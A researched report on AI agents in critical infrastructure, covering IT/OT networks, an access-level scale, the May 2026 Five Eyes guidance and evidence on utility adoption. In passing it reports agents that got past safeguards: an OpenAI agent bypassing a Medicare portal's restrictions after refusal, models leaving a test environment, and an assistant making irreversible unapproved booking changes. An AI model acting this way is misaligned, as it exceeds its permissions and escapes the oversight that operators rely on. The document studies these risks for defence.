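# AI agents inside critical infrastructure networks: deployment, risks and the response of security agencies

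## What an AI agent is and how it connects to an operator's networks

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, to choose and carry out actions through connected tools without a person approving each step. Infrastructure operators, which run essential services such as electricity, water, telecoms, hospitals, payments and transport, have begun to use agents in their own networks. Such systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Other agents enter from outside without the operator's consent. What an agent can do in a network depends on its permissions and on whether the systems it can reach handle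 office work or run physical equipment.

### Critical infrastructure

The US Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001 as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. That definition is still law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of US infrastructure, keeps the official list of 16 sectors, *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defence industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation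 systems; and water and wastewater.

Private companies own much of this infrastructure, and federal programmes to protect it often depend on their willingness to take part, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The list of sectors may come to matter less. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told a conference that the agency is shifting its focus from whole sectors to the particular systems whose disruption would do the most harm, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. His examples included health care databases and power grid connections, so a critical system need not operate physical equipment.

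### The parts of an agent and one cycle of its work

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text, which the surrounding software turns into action. A tool is a program, database or interface that the agent can call to read information or change something, such as a search over repair manuals or a script that restarts a server. Data sources supply facts that the model lacks, and memory stores notes for later steps or jobs. A trigger is a condition, such as an incoming email or an alarm, that starts the agent without a typed question. Permissions determine which systems and accounts the tools may access. The designer also sets a goal, such as "minimise downtime for this server", an example given by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. Some agents can start other agents and assign them parts of the job.

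A hypothetical agent at a water company has the job of keeping pump repairs up to date. A report that one pump is vibrating more than usual triggers the agent. The surrounding software assembles a block of text containing the standing instructions, the goal, descriptions of the available tools and the report. From this text the model produces a request in a fixed format, here a call to the maintenance database for the pump's repair history. The software checks that the agent's account has permission for the call, runs it and adds the answer to the text. The text now includes the fact that a bearing is overdue for replacement, and from it the model produces a second request, to open a work order. The software runs that request too, and the work-order system returns a reference number. The model then produces a closing message instead of another request, and the run ends.

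The model never accesses the database directly, so the operator can limit an agent with ordinary security controls, by restricting its accounts and tools and having the software run checks before each call. But the model receives instructions and returned data as one body of text, and whatever a tool sends back can influence its next action.

### Chatbots, forecasting models and fixed rules

An AI agent may run on the same language model as a chatbot, but an agent's software executes the model's requests, whereas a person reads a chatbot's reply and decides what to do with it. A customer-service chatbot that can change a billing address without staff approval is an agent, even if its vendor doesn't call it one.

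Forecasting models are older and narrower than agents. They take in measurements and return a number or a category, such as the chance that a generator will fail within 30 days, and a planner then decides whether to schedule a repair. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, which published principles for AI in industrial systems with partner agencies in December 2025, note that engineers in critical infrastructure have used such machine learning and statistical models for many years. A utility that says it "uses AI" may therefore be using a forecasting model and no agents.

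AI agents are most often confused with fixed-rule automation, which also acts without a person. Utilities have relied for decades on controllers that start a pump without anyone's approval when a tank falls below a set level, so autonomy alone does not make an agent new. An engineer wrote the controller's rule in advance and could test it, and the same reading produces the same response each time. The water company's agent followed a sequence of steps that nobody had written down. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so identical inputs can lead to different outputs.

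Official terms vary. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian edition of the May guidance, describes agents as systems that rely on a language model, while the December 2025 principles include some systems that combine other machine-learning techniques. An executive order of 29 September 2026 also requires US executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the same technologies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

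### The IT network and the OT network

An operator's information technology (IT) network holds its office and business systems, such as email, billing, records and security software. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that monitor and run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes the control loop as the basic unit of OT in its 2023 guide to the subject. A sensor measures a quantity such as water pressure. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve motor, which changes the pressure. These loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

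The controller in such a loop is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that stores and runs an engineer's instructions. Where equipment is spread over a wide area, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system supervises the PLCs. Its software and communications equipment collect readings from remote sites, show them to staff in a control centre and carry commands back. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls field devices at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds and can send them new set points. A database called a historian stores past readings.

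IT and OT networks have different priorities. In IT, the confidentiality and accuracy of data come first, and restarting a faulty machine is usually acceptable. In OT, human safety comes first, followed by protection of the physical process, and a restart may be unacceptable because the process cannot stop. OT components typically last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT components, so software in the control network is often old. Engineers have to test each update thoroughly and may have to schedule an outage weeks ahead. Language models are poorly suited to this setting because their answers and response times vary, and CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that AI systems may not meet OT's timing requirements.

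NIST recommends several barriers between the networks:

- Firewalls filter the traffic that crosses from one side to the other.
- A demilitarised zone, a small network in between, allows the two sides to exchange data without a direct connection.
- One-way gateways let readings out of OT and let nothing back in.
- Separate logins keep a stolen office password from opening the control network.

An agent can use data from operational technology (OT) without any access to the OT itself if the control network sends out a copy of its readings for the agent to work on. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate encourage this arrangement. They say that language models are typically used in the business networks and forecasting models closer to the equipment.

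In practice, the boundary is incomplete. Operators connect control systems to business networks so that managers can follow production, and field sites often have remote access for repairs. In May 2026, CISA asked operators to plan for cutting OT off from business and third-party networks and running that way for weeks or months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. The request implies that these networks are still connected. Some PLCs are exposed directly to the internet, and Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems* relays a CISA warning that intruders had reached such devices. Edwards (2026), in *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs*, reported that the attackers had targeted equipment from at least three manufacturers. Neither account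 mentions AI agents, but an agent could use the same connections.

### Five levels of access

"An agent in a power company" can mean anything from a document search to a program that operates breakers, so the scale below sorts agents by what they are allowed to do. It was created for this report and has no official standing.

| Access level | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read documents | Answers a technician's question from repair manuals |
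| 2 | Read operating data and recommend | Reads a pump's vibration history and advises an inspection |
| 3 | Change business records | Opens a work order or corrects a customer's bill |
| 4 | Change IT or security settings | Disables a user account or edits a firewall rule |
| 5 | Command physical equipment | Sends a PLC a new set point for water pressure |

An agent's level depends on its permissions, not its task. An agent meant only to read manuals is at level 3 if its account can also edit bills. Such excess permissions are a known problem, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The level also depends on whether a person reviews and carries out the agent's suggestions. An agent that suggests a new pressure setting is at level 2 if a human operator checks and enters it, but at level 5 if the suggestion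 goes straight to the controller.

The levels describe kinds of access and are only a rough guide to harm. For example, a level 4 agent that removes a firewall rule between IT and OT does not move any equipment itself, but it may allow someone else to do so.

An agent that can only read data can also have physical effects when people act on its reports. NIST counts a monitoring system as OT even when its sensors have no direct connection to any actuator, because a person completes the loop, as when a sensor detects heat in a server room and control-room staff switch on extra cooling. If the water company's agent wrongly summarises the vibration readings as normal, the crew leaves a failing pump in service. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that giving such statements to decision-makers could lead to unsafe operating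 conditions, equipment damage and production halts, and they advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

The intrusions into internet-facing PLCs offer some supporting evidence from outside AI. The attackers interfered with the controllers' project files and also altered the data on operators' screens, which they evidently thought worth doing. Automation World reports that disruption and financial loss followed, though it is unclear how much of the loss came from the false readings.

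### Three ways an agent comes to be inside

An AI agent most commonly enters an operator's network when the operator installs it or buys a product that contains it. The operator then chooses the agent's level of access and can withdraw it. The operator has less control when the agent comes as a feature of a supplier's product. Operational technology vendors have begun to build AI into their devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise buyers to demand details of these AI features and the ability to disable them. This category also includes cases where an outsider tricks an installed agent into misusing its permissions, because the outsider has not introduced a new agent.

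An attacker can also run their own agent against the operator. CISA uses the term "agentic offensive frameworks" for attack software that uses language models to automate stages of an intrusion. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes a CISA statement that the agency has responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks, some at critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA gave no number. Some of these incidents may not have involved an agent in the full sense, because a person can still direct the stages that the software does not automate.

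The last possibility is that an AI developer's agent enters an operator's network unintentionally while doing another task. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent was taking part in an internal test of its capabilities and bypassed the portal's restrictions after being refused. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. The portal publishes statistics and controls no equipment, so the case is evidence only of entry into a government health system.

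The operator does not set an access level for an agent that comes from outside. What the agent can reach depends on the weaknesses and logins it finds, and the operator may not know it is there. For example, OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion on 11 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, and notified the Australian agency responsible for the portal on 10 September.

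## What six security agencies said in May 2026

On the first page of their May 2026 guidance, the six agencies wrote that AI agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". Their main advice, on the same page, was that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They published no evidence for the statement about deployment, and the advice can be read in more than one way. News reports have since made both sound stronger or weaker than the original.

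### Authors, audience and legal status

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, appears to have led the work. Its co-authors were CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The five countries form the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a legal commentary, the guidance is the partnership's first cyber security guidance specifically about agents and contains more than 100 recommendations.

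The agencies wrote for governments, infrastructure operators and industry. They addressed each group of recommendations to developers, vendors or operators, and suggested that operators buying a finished agent consult the design recommendations when choosing a supplier.

The guidance is not legally binding, although other rules may still apply to an operator's agents. A disclaimer at the end describes the material as general, warns readers not to treat it as legal advice and rejects responsibility for any loss from relying on it.

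### Five risks and the place of existing security practice

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented example.

| Risk | Meaning | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excess permissions increase the damage from a break-in | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems and email |
| Design and configuration | Poor setup leaves security gaps before work begins | A customer-support agent uses a scheduling component that nobody vetted |
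| Behaviour | An agent acts in unintended ways or an attacker manipulates it | A software-update agent deletes firewall logs because a user asks it to |
| Structure | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Several agents accept and pass on one another's errors |
| Accountability | People struggle to trace the cause of an action | Several agents jointly approve payments or update records |

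AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, so the agencies advise operators to manage agents through existing security practices, such as identity management, monitoring and incident response, rather than create a separate discipline. A hospital, for example, would give an agent an account, restrict its permissions and include it in incident plans, as it does with other software.

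The agencies also acknowledge the limits of this approach. Governance designed for people doesn't always suit agents. For example, an annual review of permissions may be adequate for an employee whose job rarely changes, but an agent can start other agents and assign them work within a single task. Existing catalogues of threats concentrate on language models, so they may miss attacks specific to agents. The agencies say that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Operators can therefore use existing frameworks to decide who is responsible for an agent and how to restrict it, but not to test reliably whether it is safe.

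### The evidence behind the deployment claim

The agencies do not name any operator that uses an agent, say how many do, or cite any incident. Their examples involve office and IT systems or have no particular setting. On the five-level scale of access, the purchasing and customer-support agents are at level 3, because they can change business records, and the software-update agent is at level 4. None controls physical equipment. The agencies also acknowledge that threat intelligence about agents is "still evolving" and that industry reports focus more on misuse of AI platforms than on threats unique to agents.

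The claim may still be correct. CISA and its partners advise infrastructure operators and respond to intrusions, and they may know of deployments they can't make public. But "increasingly" could refer to a few dozen trials or thousands of agents in daily use, and readers can't tell from the guidance which it is, which sectors have adopted agents, or what those agents are allowed to do.

The agencies' announcements differ on how widely agents are used. In its bulletin of 1 May 2026, CISA described agents as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments". Two weeks later the UK's NCSC wrote more cautiously that agents were "starting to appear in real organisations", in its blog post *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), which New Business republished. The NCSC's statement would be true even if only a handful of companies had begun to use agents, whereas CISA's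 implies a trend in essential services.

On 24 July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) repeated the advice in the guidance after OpenAI models left a test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. On 11 August ASD responded to a news report about an AI assistant that had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system, reserving classes outside the permitted period and removing another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. ASD presented the case as an example of the behaviour risks in the guidance. Both events support the warning that agents can pursue a goal in unintended ways, but neither shows that infrastructure operators have installed agents. CISA's later alert about AI-assisted intrusions, which MeriTalk dates to 30 November, involves infrastructure organisations but concerns attackers' tools.

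The agencies give little advice on physical equipment. They define their subject as agents in IT environments and refer readers to the December 2025 principles for AI governance in OT. A water company that wanted an agent to adjust pumps would find almost no advice, though it would find plenty for an agent that handles invoices.

### How news reports changed the claim

CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* went further than the agencies did, stating in its summary that "most organizations" give agents far more access than they can safely monitor or control. The guidance does not estimate how many organisations do this. The agencies write that organisations "often grant permissions too broadly" during design, and elsewhere they warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. CyberScoop seems to have combined these points and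 changed "often" to "most".

Three days after publication, InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026) made a similar claim in Greek. It said that agents "often" have access that organisations cannot safely monitor or control, and attributed the warning directly to the guidance. CyberScoop's statement may be true, but establishing it would take a survey, and the agencies did not cite one. A reader who knew the guidance only from these reports could easily conclude that six agencies had measured the problem.

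News coverage also changed the agencies' advice on low-risk tasks. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* told readers to use agents only "where strictly necessary". The agencies never set that test, though they do suggest looking for simpler options first and dropping low-value processes. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* softened the agencies' "only" to "ideally". TechInformed treated low-risk work as the first stage, before an organisation gives its agents more autonomy. The accounts differ partly because the guidance supports both a strict and a gradual reading.

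### Mission-critical systems and low-risk tasks

In the introduction, the agencies say that agents already "support mission-critical capabilities", and three paragraphs later they advise using agents only for low-risk tasks. The two statements are consistent, because the first describes current practice and the second is a recommendation. But an operator already using an agent needs to know whether to withdraw it.

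Whether existing uses comply depends on what "support" means. The hypothetical water company's repair agent supports an essential service, but a mistaken work order does little harm and a supervisor can cancel it. An agent can therefore do a low-risk task inside a mission-critical organisation, and if "support" is read to allow such tasks, many existing uses would already comply. But the agent's permissions have to be as narrow as its task. In the agencies' purchasing example, routine office work becomes dangerous because the agent can also alter contracts and approve payments.

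Other parts of the guidance describe a starting point rather than the fixed limit that the word "only" suggests. In their conclusion, the agencies recommend gradual deployment, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". They also recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in phases. They want a person to approve high-impact actions such as system resets, and they want agents to use temporary credentials for privileged operations. These controls would make little sense if agents never did anything consequential. The agencies add that an agent approved for low-risk work must not be able to move into riskier work by itself, which leaves any expansion to people.

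The announcements are similarly divided on whether to limit agents to low-risk tasks. On the day of publication, the Australian Signals Directorate told organisations to deploy agents incrementally and only for such tasks. The NSA mentioned gradual deployment but no such limit in a press release dated 30 April 2026. CISA recommended that organisations "begin with" low-risk uses, in text reprinted in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, but omitted this from the recommendations listed in its separate bulletin. In its blog post, the UK agency advised organisations both to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to start with tightly restricted pilots before expanding.

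ASD's notice of 24 July is the clearest evidence on this question. In it, ASD advises organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". ASD also says that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence, which often involves changing security settings and so requires level 4 access. A permanent restriction to low-risk tasks would be hard to reconcile with that view, so the more plausible reading is that operators should keep agents on such tasks until they have good grounds to allow more.

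The agencies do not make clear what would count as good grounds, and they do not define "low-risk". They ask each organisation to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce its role. Two power companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent and both claim to have followed the guidance. An operator that accepts the agencies' low opinion of current evaluation methods would struggle to justify expanding an agent's role today. So for sensitive systems, the strict and gradual readings lead to much the same decision for now.

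### Canada's edition and later advice

Canada published a web edition on 21 July 2026 and modified it on 10 September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security shortened the title to *Careful adoption of agentic AI* and made small changes to the wording:

- Agents support "mission-critical systems", where the original has "mission-critical capabilities". CISA had already used the Canadian wording in its May announcement.
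- Organisations should adopt agents "cautiously by carefully assessing" their use, where the original recommends adoption "with security in mind".
- Agents rely on a large language model. In the original, such a model is only one example of the AI model at an agent's centre.

The first change makes the deployment claim slightly more concrete, since an agent can connect to a particular system, but Canada's introduction still doesn't name one. The second change makes the tone more cautious. Canada kept the advice to use agents "only" for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so an official edition still had the strict wording months after CISA softened it in an announcement.

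The agencies do not appear to have revised the guidance jointly, and New Zealand's page for it still gives 1 May as the publication date. Individual agencies have published separate documents. The Australian Signals Directorate has issued further advice on the software that surrounds an agent's model, which it calls the harness, according to its notice *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*. On 20 August the UK's NCSC published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that formal guidance will eventually replace that advice.

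### Reactions

The industry analyst firm Forrester welcomed the guidance in *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*. It stressed the authority of six national agencies acting together and predicted wide adoption. Forrester also had a commercial reason to welcome the guidance, because the article presents the firm's own security framework, AEGIS, as a way to put the advice into practice.

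The legal commentary on Mondaq was more reserved. It called the guidance useful but advised companies to weigh the recommendations against business priorities, the pace of innovation and their own tolerance for risk. It did not call the advice too strict, but it treated the low-risk limit as something a company may decide to exceed.

Two security executives made related arguments in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, although both were discussing government help in general. David Soto, chief information security officer of the security company Trellix, called the US government's efforts "barely starting" and wanted officials to amend existing policies to spell out what each requirement means for an agent. This is compatible with the six agencies' preference for existing frameworks, but Soto wanted more detail than a general instruction to apply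 them. Chris Harris, who runs the public-sector business of the security company DTEX, argued that organisations have to accept some risk and learn from using agents, because adversaries will use them anyway. That is a reason not to wait for standards to mature, but it doesn't show that an operator should begin with its most sensitive systems.

Infrastructure bodies mostly passed the guidance on. WaterISAC, which shares security information among US water utilities, posted a notice on 7 May (Snow 2026, *CISA and Partners Release Guidance for Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*). The American Hospital Association's *Agencies issue guidance on adopting agentic AI systems* summarised the contents without commenting on them. Public comment is much harder to find from companies that run power, water or hospital systems, which would know whether a low-risk limit rules out anything they already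 do.

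## Where agents are in use and how good the evidence is

Duke Energy, which runs one of the largest electricity networks in the United States, uses AI agents in its studies of new grid connections. The six agencies named no operator or specific task when they wrote that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure. Other utilities have described their AI in more general terms. Surveys report percentages, but some count AI of every kind, not only agents. Several US states have begun to ask utilities directly what they use.

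### Duke Energy's agents for grid-connection studies

Before a new power plant or a large customer such as a data centre connects to the grid, the utility has to check that the network can carry the extra power. In this check, called an interconnection study, engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid and run simulations to see whether any lines would overload. They then work out which upgrades the project needs.

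Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, developed a program called Agentic Grid Planning with help from Duke's engineers. Its agents prepare the data for a study, run the analyses and coordinate the steps, according to the trade magazine T&D World. They work with the simulation software, grid models, scripts and engineering standards that a utility's planners already use. The simulation software still does the physics calculations, and it always gives the same results for the same inputs. Engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions.

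This arrangement keeps the language model out of the calculation. But an agent could still enter the wrong capacity for a power line, and the software would then produce a precise answer from that incorrect figure. The engineers therefore have to check the inputs as well as the results.

The agents best fit level 2 of the five-level scale, because they work on data and people decide what to do with the output. But T&D World does not list their permissions, and if the agents' accounts can overwrite the grid models that the rest of the company relies on, they are at level 3. AWS also manages the agents, so Duke depends on its supplier for part of the control over them.

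Duke's engineers already use the agents for portions of the interconnection process. John Pressley, a managing director at Duke, said in the announcement, "Our engineers lead the work and make all final engineering decisions." The announcement is weaker evidence of wider use. The companies are still working on an extension to the planning of large loads, such as data centres. AWS also offers the program to other qualified utilities and grid operators, but this does not show that any of them has adopted it.

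AWS says the agents cut Duke's data preparation from about two weeks of manual work to hours. This is a supplier's figure for one part of a study. T&D World gives no error rate, number of completed studies or estimate of the time engineers spend checking the agents' work. The time saved would be small for a single project, since US projects that began operating in 2025 had spent a median of more than five years in the interconnection process.

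The effect could matter more across the whole interconnection queue. At the end of 2025, more than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting to connect to the US transmission grid. Federal rules set deadlines for the interconnection studies, and AWS says there are too few qualified engineers to do them. These pressures help explain why a utility would try agents in planning before other kinds of work. They may also leave engineers less time for the checks that this use of agents depends on.

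### What other utilities have described

Slides from NEETRAC (2026), an electricity research centre at Georgia Tech, summarise interviews with two unnamed US utilities. One is a cooperative with fewer than a million customers. It has deployed generative AI (models that produce text or images) throughout the organisation, and its staff can ask a private language model questions about plant documents. The other is an investor-owned company with fewer than four million customers. It uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, and is piloting a specialised language model on its own computers.

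Answering questions from documents is level 1 work. The slides do not describe either company's software as choosing and carrying out actions, so these tools may be chatbots rather than agents. The cooperative also listed "SCADA synthetic data" among its uses. These are artificial records that imitate a control system's readings. A company can use them to test software without touching the real system, so the entry is not evidence that a language model has access to the cooperative's controls.

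Three New York power organisations that use AI have agreed to be named, or regulators have named them, but less detail is available. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of articles from a trade publication, reports that Consolidated Edison uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and the early detection of faulty equipment. National Grid has deployed GridCARE, a system to help free up grid capacity for large customers. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data so that it can manage vegetation better.

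None of these descriptions establishes that the software is an agent. Analyzing drone images usually takes image recognition, which doesn't require a language model. Customer service could involve an agent, but Consolidated Edison did not say what its software is allowed to do.

| Operator | Use of AI | Status | Is it an agent? | Access level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Energy | Prepares data and runs steps of grid-connection studies | In use | Yes | 2, if it cannot change shared records |
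| Unnamed cooperative | Answers questions about plant documents | In use | Unclear | 1 |
| Unnamed investor-owned utility | Office assistant | In use | Unclear | At least 1 |
| Unnamed investor-owned utility | Specialised language model | Pilot | Unclear | Unclear |
| Consolidated Edison | Customer service, inspections and mapping | In use | Unclear | Unclear |
| National Grid | Helps free up grid capacity for large customers | In use | Unclear | Unclear |
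| New York Power Authority | Analyses drone data on vegetation | Has been used | Probably not | Not applicable |

All of these cases come from the electricity industry. Banks, hospitals, telecoms companies and transport operators have different systems and different reasons to automate, so the table is a poor guide to how they use agents.

### What the adoption surveys measured

The largest of the surveys, Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026), covers industrial AI in general rather than agents in particular. The networking company and Sapio Research surveyed more than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries and 21 industrial sectors. The results cover companies with annual revenue above $100 million, which leaves out small operators such as most town waterworks. Just over 175 respondents, roughly one in six, came from utilities, according to Cisco's edition for that sector. Another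 350 came from manufacturers, whose answers differed somewhat from the overall result: 68% were deploying AI and 19% considered their deployments mature, according to Smart Industry's *New Cisco AI study sees widening execution gap, strain on manufacturing infrastructure* (2026).

Cisco's main result is that 61% of organisations use AI in live industrial operations and 20% have mature deployments, but descriptions of the 61% vary. Cisco's press release describes these organisations as "using AI in live industrial operations", while its blog post, *Industrial AI progress pressure and the path to scale*, describes them as "deploying AI". TechInformed reported that their AI was "in broad or mature deployment", which would exclude a factory halfway through installing its first system, even though that factory is deploying AI. Only the original question and answer options could show what the figure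 means.

On any of these wordings, the 61% covers AI in general. De Looper (2026) reported in *Industrial AI adoption is surging despite growing security and infrastructure concerns* that the leading uses were process automation, supply chains and quality inspection. Half of respondents named robotics and autonomous systems among the technologies behind their industrial AI, and 47% named vision systems. A company could be among the 61% because it uses a camera to spot cracked parts, without any language model. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells networks, and 97% of respondents expected AI to increase the demand on them.

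451 Research, S&P Global's technology research group, asked IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas companies about agentic AI (S&P Global, 31 March 2026). Agentic AI was "fully integrated" across the organisation at 27% of the companies, and another 33% had adopted it in specific departments or projects. Across all industries, the shares were 18% and 27%. S&P Global's article gives no sample size, exact question or definition of agentic AI, and it does not separate utilities from oil and gas companies in these results.

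The survey may overstate how much energy companies rely on agents. Only 24% of them called rules-based AI fully integrated and 23% said the same of pattern recognition, both lower than the share for agentic AI. Yet power companies have used fixed rules and forecasting models for decades, and language-model agents are new. Respondents may have counted any assistant based on a language model as agentic. Or "fully integrated" may measure how widely a company has spread a technology rather than how much it relies on it. An office assistant can be on every employee's computer, while a forecasting model that the whole grid depends on may belong to a single department.

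The energy companies reported a high level of integration but also many failed projects. They classified 37% of the AI projects they had started in the previous 12 months as successfully deployed and 34% as terminated, including 9% that they had shut down after deployment. The termination rate across all industries was 26%. Even so, the energy companies expected the share with fully integrated agentic AI to rise from 27% to 38% within a year.

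The third survey covers a narrower activity, protecting operational technology (OT) from attack. Takepoint Research conducted it for the security companies Nozomi Networks and BlastWave and the publication Industrial Cyber. According to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for this purpose, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one security function. The headline overstates what this figure means, because the 7.9% would exclude a company that relies heavily on one well-tested intrusion detection system, as well as a company that uses AI everywhere except in OT security.

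Takepoint's figures for agents are lower still, with 5.0% of respondents having an agent in production for an OT security function and 16.2% running a pilot or trial. Nozomi Networks did not give the sample size or the questions in its press release. It reported the share of respondents using AI for each of four functions, ranging from 22.2% for incident response to 33.8% for threat detection. The four shares add up to 112%, which would be very hard to reach if only 7.9% used AI for more than one function, so they probably include pilots or plans. Both sponsors sell security products for industrial networks and gain if readers conclude that operators have fallen behind.

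In an earlier survey, from October 2025, 96% of more than 160 executives at utilities, oil and gas companies and renewables companies called AI a strategic focus, but 42% were still exploring it or at an early stage, according to the trade magazine POWER. The magazine described utilities as cautious about new technology, whereas S&P Global found that energy companies had adopted agents faster than other industries. Both could be true if companies adopt software quickly in their offices but slowly near their equipment.

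| Survey | Respondents | What the main figure counts | Does it concern agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Over 1,000 in 21 industrial sectors, just over 175 of them in utilities | 61% with AI in live industrial operations | No, AI of every kind |
| S&P Global | Utilities and oil and gas companies | 27% with agentic AI "fully integrated" | Yes, but without a published definition |
| Takepoint | People who work with industrial systems | 7.9% with AI in several OT security functions | No, though a separate question found 5.0% with agents in production |
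| October 2025 survey | Over 160 energy executives | 96% with AI as a strategic focus | No, and it concerns intentions |

A power company with no agent doing regular work could answer every survey truthfully and still give a different impression in each. Suppose it forecasts demand with a statistical model, gives every employee an office assistant and is testing an agent that sorts security alerts from its control network. Cisco could count it among the 61% because of the forecasting model. A manager who considers the assistant an agent could tell S&P Global that agentic AI is fully integrated, while a colleague with a stricter definition would report a single project. Takepoint would count the company among the 16.2% with a pilot.

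### The New York inquiry and requests in other states

New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how the state's utilities use AI on 17 September 2026. The inquiry relies on utilities to report on themselves, although Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, called it an audit. The commission's order gives electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file a written inventory of every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for managing AI.

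The order starts the process and contains no results. The 60 days end on 16 November 2026 if they run from the date of the order. Utilities must then report twice a year, and the commission plans to use the information to decide what further rules it needs (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). A National Grid spokesperson said the company would provide its inventory.

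An inventory of named uses would be better evidence than a survey percentage, because a reader could see what each system does. But the commission's broad definition of an AI system includes any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. That covers both a model that forecasts storm damage and an agent that sends out repair crews. Officials told WXXI News that they would look at the type of AI, such as machine learning or generative AI. That would help, but to identify agents, the commission would also need to know what each system can do without a person's approval.

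Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's utility regulator for a review that would record the level of human oversight for each AI system. They also asked about outside suppliers and about AI in customer systems, metering and power-plant maintenance, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Tong said his office knew the state's utilities were using AI but that the extent was not public. The utilities do not yet have to answer, because the petition is only a request.

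Arizona began before either state. Its utility regulator asked electric, gas and water companies how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and scheduled a workshop for October 2026, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). Those questions would cover Duke Energy's agents if they worked in Arizona, but might not cover an agent that handled customer bills or changed firewall settings.

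### Agents installed without approval

An employee who connects an AI tool to a work account without permission may create an agent that the operator doesn't know about. Security specialists call this shadow AI. The evidence that it happens at infrastructure operators is indirect, and shows how an agent could go unnoticed but not how many have.

Energy companies often acquire AI as part of other products. In the S&P Global survey, 46% had received AI over the previous 12 months as an upgrade or add-on to an existing application, and 45% had received it embedded in hardware. S&P Global also wrote that the spread of AI in the industry had "not always been strategically planned". A utility could renew the contract for its maintenance software and find that the new version includes an agent. The utility would have approved the product, but perhaps nobody would have examined the agent or its permissions.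 The percentages cover AI of every kind, so they do not show how often companies acquire agents this way.

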